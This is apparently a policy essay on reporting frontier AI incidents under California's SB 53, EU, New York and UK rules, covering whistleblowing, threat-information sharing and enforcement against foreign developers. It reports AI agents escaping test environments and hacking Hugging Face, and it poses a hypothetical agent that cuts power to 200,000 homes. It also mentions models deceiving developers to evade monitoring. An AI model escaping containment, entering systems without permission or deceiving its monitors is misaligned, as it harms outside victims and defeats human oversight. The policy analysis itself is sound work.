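In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these events triggered California's law, SB 53. According to Pho, the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

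SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident," which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, actually causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

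A hack that exposes a company's data but injures nobody will usually fit none of these.

That definition is too narrow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) explains that such a law is supposed to produce evidence for future policy, and a model's escape from a testing environment can reveal the same weakness whether it causes no harm or later blacks out a city. In November, the Governor of California recommended expanding incident reporting after what his office called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere.

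OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could both get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would probably cover the Hugging Face hack, but it might not cover an agent that shut down a factory without reading any confidential files.

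A broader clause could read: "A developer must report any event in which its model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or evades a control meant to contain it, whether or not anyone suffers harm." The bill should exempt behavior that stays inside a test designed to provoke it, or developers would have to report each time such a test succeeded.

The duty to monitor is as important as the definition. The statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, although a California State Assembly analysis described the period as starting with the incident itself. Escapes can go on for a long time, and Constantin mentions a breakout by OpenAI's agents that lasted months before the July hack. A company that never looks for escapes never discovers one, so its deadline never starts. A bill could prevent this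 by starting the deadline when the developer discovered the incident or should have discovered it.

### The deadlines applied to one escape

Suppose that at noon on Monday, March 6, 2028, a developer discovers that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment, entered a power company's network and cut off electricity to 200,000 homes. Power returns after six hours, and nobody seems to be hurt. The table applies the reporting periods that CSIS compared.

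| Regime | Must the developer report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, unless the agent deceived the developer's monitoring and showed a higher catastrophic risk | March 21, or noon on March 7 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Illinois | If the event meets the state's definition | The same as California |
| New York | If the event meets the state's definition | Noon on March 9, or noon on March 7 for imminent danger |
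| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the developer has signed the code and the model is on the EU market | March 8 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, March 11 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Michigan's House Bill 4668 | The developer decides whether and how to report | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law requires it | None |

The EU deadline depends on how serious the blackout was. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident refers to a serious and *irreversible* disruption of infrastructure. Power returned after six hours, so the developer could argue that this was only a cybersecurity breach and take five days to report it instead of two. A drafter who wants early warning of blackouts should leave out the word "irreversible."

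Now suppose that a woman who depended on an electric ventilator died during the blackout. The agent would now count as an out-of-control model that caused a death, so California's 15-day deadline would apply. In the EU, the deadline for reporting a death on its own is ten days, but that wouldn't give the developer more time to report the disruption or the breach.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most events count as critical safety incidents only after someone has been hurt. If a developer lost control of a model that then caused a blackout, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone while hospital generators ran low on fuel. The 24-hour deadline should apply to any loss of control that puts lives at risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

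Except when lives are in immediate danger, the EU code usually gives developers less time to report an incident than California and Illinois do. Both states allow 15 days for a disruption that the EU code requires developers to report within two to five days. CSIS concludes that the EU gives developers more time than most US bills do, which is true when lives are in immediate danger, since the US deadline is then 24 hours and the shortest in the EU code is two days.

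A good bill would require a short first notice within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, and a full technical account within 30 days. Longer deadlines have some merit, because on the first day a developer may not know how the agent got out, and engineers who are writing a report aren't fixing the problem. But a company can write a first notice like California's in an hour. California requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model, and it lets developers amend the report later.

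California's reporting section doesn't require the developer to warn the power company, which needs the information most. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make technology providers notify customers of significant incidents. A similar rule wouldn't help the power company in this example, because it isn't the developer's customer. One more sentence in a frontier bill would require the warning: "The developer must tell any organization whose systems its model has entered as soon as it knows which organization that is."

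### Why a company would admit to an incident

Reporting an incident can expose a company to bad publicity, a fine or a lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in the summer, and by November 16 California was suing it. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. The lawsuit may be justified, but other companies will notice that the state sued a developer that had disclosed its own incident. OpenAI might have gained little by staying silent, since Hugging Face might have exposed the hack anyway. But a company could hide an escape much more easily if it had no outside victim.

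A company's lawyers might calculate that hiding an incident costs less than disclosing it. Suppose disclosure leads to $50 million in expected legal costs, while hiding the incident carries a 20% chance that someone finds out. If someone does, the company pays the same $50 million plus SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. Hiding the incident then costs 20% of $51 million on average, or $10.2 million, so disclosure costs almost five times as much. If nothing else changed, the fine for hiding an incident would have to be $200 million for the two choices to cost the same.

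Legal protection for reports can lower that figure. If protection reduced the cost of disclosing to $20 million, a $50 million fine would be enough. Three kinds of protection are useful.

An exemption from public-records law is the easiest protection to justify. Without it, a rival or a journalist could request an incident report the day after the developer filed it. California exempts incident reports, employee reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may still pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the statutory section doesn't require them to remove anything.

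A bill needs separate rules for keeping incident reports confidential inside the government. California's law restricts reports about internal use of models to staff who specifically need the information, but its reporting section sets no equivalent limit for incidents after release. Either kind of report could describe how an agent got past a safeguard, which could help someone do it again. The developer should therefore leave the technical method out of the first notice and put it in an annex that only a few cleared specialists can read, on a secure system.

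Keeping incident reports out of lawsuits is more controversial, because it can also protect careless companies from their victims. The best compromise is to bar the report as evidence of fault but still let victims sue over the conduct it describes. In the hypothetical blackout, the ventilator patient's family couldn't use the developer's report to prove fault, but they could still demand the server logs and question the engineers in court. A developer that reports late or lies should lose this protection.

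### Employees who report

If a developer decides that an incident isn't reportable, or hopes that nobody notices it, an employee can be the government's only source. Whistleblower protection stops employers from punishing employees who report. CSIS describes it as a cheap measure that AI safety researchers commonly consider highly effective. Of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, only New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 lack it. The EU AI Act falls under a general EU whistleblowing directive, which CSIS considers quite strict.

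California's whistleblower protection is weaker than it looks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sets up test environments and notices that an agent has escaped may not qualify, and a contractor doing the same work doesn't, because contractors aren't employees. Workers can sometimes rely on California's general whistleblower law instead, but it mainly protects reports of illegal acts, and a dangerous escape may not be illegal.

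The narrow definition of an incident also weakens whistleblower protection. The law protects employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If a model's escape isn't a critical safety incident, the company can keep quiet about it without breaking a reporting rule. An employee who reports the escape then has to show a reasonable belief that it involved a catastrophic danger. That is hard to judge, and an employee who can't show it could lose their job.

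The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found a similar problem in Britain. It lists insufficient whistleblower protection and the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the country's ten gaps. It also points out that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so companies may not disclose incidents to it.

A better clause would protect anyone working for a developer, including contractors, who reports a reasonable belief that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. It should cancel any part of an employment contract that forbids such a report. It should also protect the person's identity when officials pass the report on, because in a safety team of six people, the details could easily reveal who wrote it. California's reporting section lists several risks for officials to consider before sharing a report, such as harm to trade secrets, but exposing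 the employee isn't one of them.

The main objection to protecting employees who report safety concerns is that they might leak trade secrets or exaggerate an ordinary disagreement. A bill can limit both risks by protecting reports to a named authority but not statements to the press, and by withdrawing protection from anyone who knowingly lies. Employers would still face some unfounded complaints, but investigating them would do much less harm than missing a real case of a model escaping.

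### Sharing between rivals

Other developers could learn a lot from the hypothetical blackout. If they use the same software to isolate their test environments, their agents might escape in the same way the next day. But a company that describes the flaw to its rivals might reveal a secret, get sued or draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators, who are suspicious of competitors discussing how they run their businesses.

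The United States dealt with the same problem for hacking in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators," such as the address of an attacking computer or the method used to defeat a security control, with each other and with the federal government. Sharing is voluntary. Companies first have to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. In return they receive several protections:

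- Nobody can sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act allows.
- Rivals that exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes don't violate antitrust law, although they still can't fix prices.
- The information is exempt from public-records requests and remains a trade secret if it was one before.
- Regulators can't use it to punish the company that shared it for otherwise lawful activity.

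Sharing with the government has nevertheless been disappointing. The main official channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary system run by the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The department's inspector general found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period.

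The Act's protections were in force throughout, so a lack of legal cover doesn't explain the decline. The inspector general attributed the fall in indicators largely to one federal agency that stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. Participation fell partly because the cybersecurity agency had no strategy for recruiting and keeping members. Companies may also have kept sharing threats with each other directly, which the Act protects but these figures don't include. A government channel can therefore fail even with strong legal protection, though this evidence doesn't show that the protection was useless.

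DHS OIG (2020), the inspector general's review of 2017 and 2018, had already advised the agency to get participants to share more, finish upgrading its systems and hire the staff it needed for training and outreach. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information and again recommended system upgrades and more staff. Both reviews still concluded that the agency had addressed the law's basic requirements. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reached the same conclusion for 2023 and 2024, but found that the agency had no final plan for the system's future.

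The Act's expiry date made planning harder. CyberScoop reported in late September 2025 that the Act was almost certain to lapse that week because Congress had not acted, and that industry groups worried about losing its legal protections. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft federal AI bill released in June 2026 would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. Companies will hesitate to build a sharing system around protections that could end at short notice, so an AI bill should make its own protections permanent or give at least two years' notice before they expire.

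The 2015 Act would cover only some AI incidents. After the blackout, the developer could probably share details of the software flaw and how the agent entered the power company's network. But the Act addresses threats to computer security. If a model had hidden its intentions from a monitoring system, or given a user new help with a biological weapon, a description of that behavior might not count as a cyber threat indicator. An AI bill could extend the same protections to "information about a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard or an attempt by a model to evade control." It should exclude prices, release dates and business plans, so that companies can't use safety meetings to collude.

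The Act's requirement for regular reviews is worth copying without changes. Inspectors general must report to Congress every two years on how agencies share threat information, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is one of these reports. Without such reviews, Congress might never have learned that participation had fallen by more than half.

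### Duplicate filings and unread reports

After the hypothetical blackout, the developer might have to notify three US states and the EU's AI Office, each with its own form, deadline and definition of an incident. The power company would probably also have to report to its energy and cybersecurity regulators. If each of ten filings took £20,000 worth of staff time, the total would be £200,000, or 0.25% of the £80 million compliance bill estimated earlier. The more serious problem is that the people who best understand the agent would spend the first days after the blackout filling in forms.

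California partly addresses duplicate reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to meet California's requirements by following the federal rules, in which case breaking those rules also violates California law. The federal law doesn't need to require a report to California, so the state could lose direct access to the information. A drafter could avoid that by having all the authorities accept a shared form that the developer files once and each authority receives.

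Too many reports can also overwhelm an agency. Suppose a broad definition leads eight developers to file 50 reports each a month. If one specialist can examine 40 a month, the agency needs ten specialists. At £100,000 each, they would cost £1 million a year, which would be worthwhile if their work lowered the yearly probability of a £100 billion harm by just 0.001 percentage points. But the history of the 2015 Act suggests that a legislature shouldn't assume an agency will hire them, so the bill should fund these posts through fees on developers.

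The specialists also need a way to decide which reports to read first. Ziosi and colleagues count this among California's important early choices. An agency could examine reports of a model entering an outside system the day they arrive, and review reports of minor evasions together once a month to look for patterns. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but sets no deadline, and it doesn't require the office to review reports from the public. In the blackout, the power company might notice the agent before the developer does, so victims' reports should get the same attention as developers' reports.

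Nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports the new laws have produced. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and there seems to be no published count for the EU. A low number in California could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies hid them, or that incidents like the Hugging Face hack didn't qualify. The summary must also be anonymous and aggregated, which is difficult when the law covers so few companies. Publishing the type of each incident and the safeguard that failed would be more useful than a total, even if the agency had to delay some details.

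### Sharing with other governments

An AI agent that escapes in California can cause a blackout in Britain. California's law lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't list foreign governments as permitted recipients. A warning to Britain would have to go through the federal government, which has no duty under that law to pass it on. A national bill can speed this up by designating an office that must warn an affected ally within 24 hours.

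Britain's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a regulator tell foreign authorities about an incident likely to have a significant impact in their jurisdiction, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The House of Commons voted by 246 to 162 against an amendment on sharing information to prosecute crimes committed outside the UK, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The amendment would have blocked such sharing with any country where the government had determined that a fair trial couldn't be guaranteed.

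Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government later chose a different limit, which would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. An amendment tabled on October 19, 2026, which would also give Britain powers over foreign AI developers, is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, so the details of any AI reporting duty are still undecided. The Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter.

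The restriction has clear advantages. A report on the blackout might describe weaknesses in Britain's power network that a hostile state could use. Developers will also be more willing to give Britain sensitive details if they know which governments might see them. And the list includes the United States, where most frontier developers are based, as well as the whole EU.

But it leaves out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which are close partners on technology, and China, whose developers release many of the leading open-weight models. Suppose British investigators find that a Chinese open-weight model can escape a widely used test environment. Japanese companies may be running the same model, and the Chinese developer may be the only one able to fix the next version. If the bill bars regulators from sharing their findings with the Japanese or Chinese government, the regulators would have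 to rely on a public warning, which could also alert attackers.

A fixed list of countries works well for full reports but is too rigid for emergencies. A British frontier bill could keep the list and add an exception: "A regulator may give any government the minimum information needed to prevent death or serious injury." In the blackout case, the regulator might send Japan the name of the faulty software and instructions for fixing it, while withholding the map of the British power network and the developer's trade secrets.

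## Applying the law to developers abroad

A country can demand an audit or an incident report only from a company that its law covers. Most countries would therefore have to apply a frontier bill to developers in the United States and China, and they would need a way to enforce it.

### Four grounds for covering a foreign company

The narrowest ground for applying the law to a foreign developer is a local office. A company with an office in London has staff, bank accounts and perhaps property that a British court can reach. But a developer can sell access to its model online without any office in the country. A law that covered only companies with a local office would also give foreign developers a reason not to open one, and Britain would then lose both the jobs and the oversight.

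Supplying the home market is a broader ground for applying the law, and the EU relies on it for frontier models. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A free download can count as supply if it is part of a commercial activity. Foreign and domestic developers face the same rule, so other governments have a harder time calling the law discriminatory.

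A supply test can miss models that never go on sale. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing. A bill can close most of this gap by covering any company that supplies a frontier model and applying the duties to its unreleased models too.

A law can also apply because people in the country use what a foreign AI system produces. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a firm in India, which scores them with its own AI system and returns the scores. The firm has sold no AI system in Europe, but the AI Act can still apply to it because the bank uses the scores there. This stops companies from avoiding the rules by outsourcing. The provision covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Extending it to frontier developers without limits would go too far, since a single translated email could make the law apply to a company that never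 sought British customers.

Harm in Britain is the broadest ground for applying the law to a developer abroad. An effects clause would cover a developer that has no office, customers or users in Britain but releases a model that a criminal in another country uses to attack a British hospital.

| Ground | American developer with a London office | Foreign developer selling access online | Chinese developer offering only free weights |
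|---|---|---|---|
| Local office | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Supply to the home market | Covered if it supplies a model | Covered | Covered if the law counts free downloads as supply |
| Output used at home | Covered if anyone there uses the output | Covered | Covered on paper, but the developer may not know who uses its model |
| Harm felt at home | Covered if the harm meets the test | Covered if the harm meets the test | Covered if the harm meets the test |

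### Limiting the effects clause

Caputo and colleagues suggest covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. American competition law has used a similar test since 1982, but it also requires the effect to be direct. If an AI bill did the same, a developer could argue that the effect was indirect when a criminal downloads its model, removes the safeguards and attacks a hospital, because the criminal's decisions come between the release and the harm. Without that requirement, the clause could cover almost every frontier model in the world, because nearly all of them could foreseeably help someone attack Britain.

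The Oxford report proposes keeping the clause for emergencies and otherwise relying on foreign regulators where possible. A drafter could make the everyday duties depend on where a model is supplied and the emergency powers depend on where it could cause harm: "Where a developer does not supply a frontier model in the United Kingdom, the regulator may use only its emergency and information powers, and only if the model could have substantial and foreseeable harmful effects there." A Chinese laboratory with no British customers would then not have to arrange a yearly audit, but the regulator could still demand information about a dangerous release.

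Britain has itself resisted other countries' attempts to apply their laws abroad. In 1980, after a series of disputes over American competition law, Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which lets ministers forbid British businesses to comply with certain foreign orders. Another government could similarly forbid its developers to comply with orders made under a British AI law, but it would have less reason to if Britain reserved its widest powers for emergencies.

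### A representative inside the market

The AI Act also gives European officials someone to contact. Before a developer from outside the EU places a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must appoint, in writing, an authorized representative in the EU. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers requests from the EU's AI Office. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

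Requiring a representative is cheap for developers, because a law firm or consultancy can do the job. But the rule mainly helps with companies that already intend to comply. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, and the representative's office may contain little more than files. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk, so the rule doesn't cover many of the companies that would be hardest for officials to contact.

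A British bill could also require a large developer without British assets to deposit a bond, from which the regulator could take any unpaid fine. If borrowing costs 5% a year, a £20 million bond would cost the company £1 million a year, much less than the £10 million assumed earlier for compliance. Start-ups and developers of free models should be exempt, since even a modest deposit might persuade them to avoid Britain.

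### The British cyber bill

The British government had not introduced its frontier AI bill when it started to seek powers over AI companies through a different one. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bill extends regulation to data centers, to companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, and to "critical suppliers" that officials designate individually.

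The government added a power over suppliers in August 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a technology vendor, restrict their use of its products, or remove its equipment. The government adapted the powers it had used against Huawei equipment in Britain's 5G networks, but removed some safeguards. Ministers wouldn't have to name the vendor publicly or send it a copy of the order.

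On October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely only on AI companies to assess their own risks. He said the government would consider how the cyber bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In a press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office specified that these threats included autonomous systems evading human oversight and promised work on how to identify and report near misses.

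The government tabled its AI amendment a week later. According to Smith, the inspection and testing powers described earlier would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, with sanctions for those that refused. An energy company's decision to use a model could be enough to bring the model's developer under the law as a critical supplier. Smith thinks the same could happen if the company built on an open-weight model.

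Suppose a British power company pays for online access to an American model and uses it to balance the grid. If the model failed or an attacker took it over, homes could lose electricity. The regulator could designate the developer as a critical supplier, then inspect its security and order tests of how the model behaves when someone sends it false data. Designation is sensible here because the developer sells a continuing service on which an essential service depends.

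If the power company instead downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, designation is much less useful. As introduced in November 2025, the bill allowed regulators to designate only direct suppliers to an essential service or another regulated provider. A developer that posts weights on a public website could argue that it does not supply the power company directly. Even if that argument failed, a British inspector would be unlikely to get into an office in Hangzhou. The August power would work better because it applies to the British buyer, so a minister could order the power company to remove the model.

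Another proposed amendment, published by the UK Parliament, would exclude software support from the "managed services" that the bill regulates directly, unless the supplier has continuing privileged access, meaning that it can change settings, install software or control the customer's network. An AI agent that administers a hospital's computers would have this access, while a chatbot that drafts the hospital's letters would not. This is a useful way to separate risky AI services from harmless ones, and a frontier bill could use it to decide which suppliers of essential services need close inspection.

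Smith objects that the government introduced the AI clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The objection is fair, because a power over foreign companies can affect trade and access to models throughout the economy, and much of its effect will depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. The secrecy of the August powers is also a problem, since a vendor that doesn't know about an order can't correct a mistake in it. Ministers should have to notify the vendor unless a judge agrees that doing so would harm national security.

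The clause had not become law by the end of November. Business Quarter reported that the House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7, 2026. Even after the bill passes, the government will need secondary legislation to bring many of its reforms into force. The bill protects essential services and would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a virus, so it would not replace a frontier AI law.

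### Enforcement without local assets

Fines work well against companies that have money in the country or want to keep selling there. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. But American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. In October 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the American website 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. A Chinese developer with no European business would have even less reason to pay.

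Governments can refuse to buy from a company that breaks the rules. A ban on public procurement is quick and needs no help from abroad, and ministers could extend it to critical sectors with powers like those in the cyber bill. The ban gives the government influence over a developer that wants public contracts, but a developer that gives its model away loses no sales. Even then, the ban protects the organizations that obey it.

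Officials can also give orders to the companies between the developer and its users. The Online Safety Act lets British courts order payment firms, advertisers, app stores and internet providers to stop dealing with a service that breaks the law. A frontier bill could add cloud companies that run models for customers to that list. Most businesses get their AI through large suppliers with offices in Britain, so an order to a few cloud companies could affect thousands of users. The British MP Sobel has proposed an emergency power of this kind in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. It would apply when an AI system used by a data center had caused or worsened a security breach.

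The case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows what these orders can achieve. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them in April after changing its privacy policy. So even a foreign company without local assets may cooperate if it wants local users. But the open weights remained available from other websites throughout, and anyone who had copied them could keep using the model.

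| Tool | American developer selling access | Downloadable Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Works if the company has local assets or wants to stay | Fails if the developer has no assets or sales to lose |
| Procurement ban | Costs the developer public contracts | Protects obedient buyers but costs the developer little |
| Order to cloud companies and app stores | Can remove the model from most businesses | Removes hosted versions, not private copies |
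| Blocking a website | Stops most ordinary users | Fails once someone copies the weights to another site |

These tools would not stop a determined criminal from using a downloaded model, but they can reduce accidents in hospitals, banks and power companies, which usually obey the law. A drafter should therefore put the enforceable duty on large local users and hosts: "A cloud provider must not offer a covered open-weight model to British customers until the regulator has received test results for that version." The rule should let anyone submit the results, because the developer may choose not to.

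The AI Security Institute can also download a Chinese developer's open-weight model and test it on the day of release, without the developer's permission. At the £2 million per evaluation assumed earlier, testing ten foreign models a year would cost £20 million. The institute couldn't fix the models, but it could warn hospitals and tell cloud companies which safeguards to add. For open-weight models, testing is probably a better use of money than pursuing a fine that the developer won't pay.

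### When a developer leaves

A large fine is more likely to make a covered developer leave a small country's market than a big one's. Suppose a developer has £30 billion in worldwide turnover and earns £200 million a year in profit from British customers, before spending £10 million a year on compliance. With a 5% annual chance of a fine worth 3% of worldwide turnover, the expected fine is £45 million a year, and the developer still expects to make £145 million by staying. In a country where it earns only £20 million, the same rules would leave it with an expected loss of £35 million.

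A smaller country can avoid this by basing ordinary fines on local sales. If the developer's local sales are £100 million and the maximum fine is 10% of that, the expected fine falls to £0.5 million and staying is profitable again. The regulator could keep the higher maximum for serious cases, such as hiding an escape or lying about a dangerous test result. A developer with few local sales would otherwise face only a small penalty, even if its model could do great damage, so the bill would also need to let the regulator remove the model from sale.

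Apart from money, a developer may leave because it fears that inspectors will leak its secrets, or that other countries will copy an expensive duty once the developer has accepted it in Britain. The release-delay figures discussed earlier can't show how companies would react to a British inspection power, so the government should publish the test procedures in draft and ask each developer which ones it would refuse.

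The effect of withdrawal also depends on how a developer supplies its models. An American company that sells access can cut off British users within hours, but an open-weight model would stay in use after its developer left, though without support or security updates. A duty that drove away the companies most able to comply could therefore leave British businesses relying on more untested models.

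### Trade retaliation

A developer's home government may object even if the developer is willing to comply. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that his administration considered unfair to American technology companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. In August he extended the threat to countries with digital regulations, and said he would both raise tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to them.

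The threats continued after the EU fined the social network X in December 2025. The US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral. That month the United States also paused a technology agreement with Britain over wider trade disagreements, including one about Britain's digital services tax.

Most of these disputes were about taxes, competition and online speech, so they don't prove that the US government would punish a narrow safety law. The United States restricted its own developers' models in June 2026, and three American states have frontier AI laws, so it would be awkward for the US government to call similar British duties an attack on American business. A British law would still risk retaliation if it covered only American companies in practice, or if ministers could choose their targets without published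 criteria.

Suppose Britain sells £60 billion worth of goods a year to the United States, and a new 10% tariff costs £6 billion. If exporters absorb a third of that, they lose £2 billion a year, before counting lost sales. A 5% chance of that tariff adds £0.1 billion to the law's expected yearly cost, compared with the £1.9 billion calculated earlier for a 5% chance of a year's lag in all AI use. On these figures, losing access to models is a much larger danger than a general tariff. Restricting chip exports could be worse than either, because it would slow AI use across the country even if every developer stayed.

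### The export directive of June 2026

The US government caused the most serious interruption of foreign access so far. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

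Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. LBC, a British radio broadcaster, reported that Amazon's cloud business was asked to revoke access for "all users in all regions." Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

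The government didn't publish the order, but an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department often sends private letters like this to chip companies, but usually about particular foreign customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also contrasts the order with the administration's decision a year earlier to rescind AI export rules because they would burden American companies.

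The order's legal basis was also uncertain. It cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A bill already before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

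The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

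The direct cost to Britain was probably small. If AI was already adding £38 billion a year to British output, and these two models accounted for 7% of that, 18 days without them would have cost about £130 million, assuming their users found no substitute. Most users could have switched to an older model or a competitor's. A hospital that relied on one of the models to find security flaws might have had more trouble, because attackers would have kept working while it looked for a replacement.

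The episode weakens the argument that light regulation is enough to secure access. Britain had no frontier AI law in June, and its users lost access to the models anyway. Smith and Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, are right to worry that strict British rules could drive developers away. But a country can only forbid the sale of a foreign model, not make a foreign company supply one, so it would still depend on decisions in Washington even if it gave up those rules to please developers.

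The safety benefit of cutting off foreigners is also uncertain. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported that the ban ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. If hackers can use a similar Chinese model, an American restriction may do more to inconvenience hospitals and banks than to stop attacks. The same would be true of a British ban on a single American model.

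According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest, and could make servers in Britain unusable by restricting access to the software that controls them. The researchers, who briefed Parliament in July, recommend secure domestic computing for critical national functions. They also want Britain to develop advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea.

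A joint model could take years and cost billions, and one 18-day suspension isn't enough evidence to justify it. Cheaper precautions make sense now. Essential services could keep a tested substitute for any foreign model they rely on, such as an open-weight model that no foreign government can switch off. The British government could also ask the US government to promise to warn allies before restricting access and to exempt their hospitals and power companies, as it did for some US organizations on June 26.

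A British regulator should not repeat the June order's mistake of demanding that a developer immediately block a particular group of users. The company might have to suspend the model for everyone, as Anthropic did. Except in an emergency, the regulator should ask developers what they can technically do and give them time to do it. It should also restrict a dangerous function, such as automated hacking, before it restricts a whole model.

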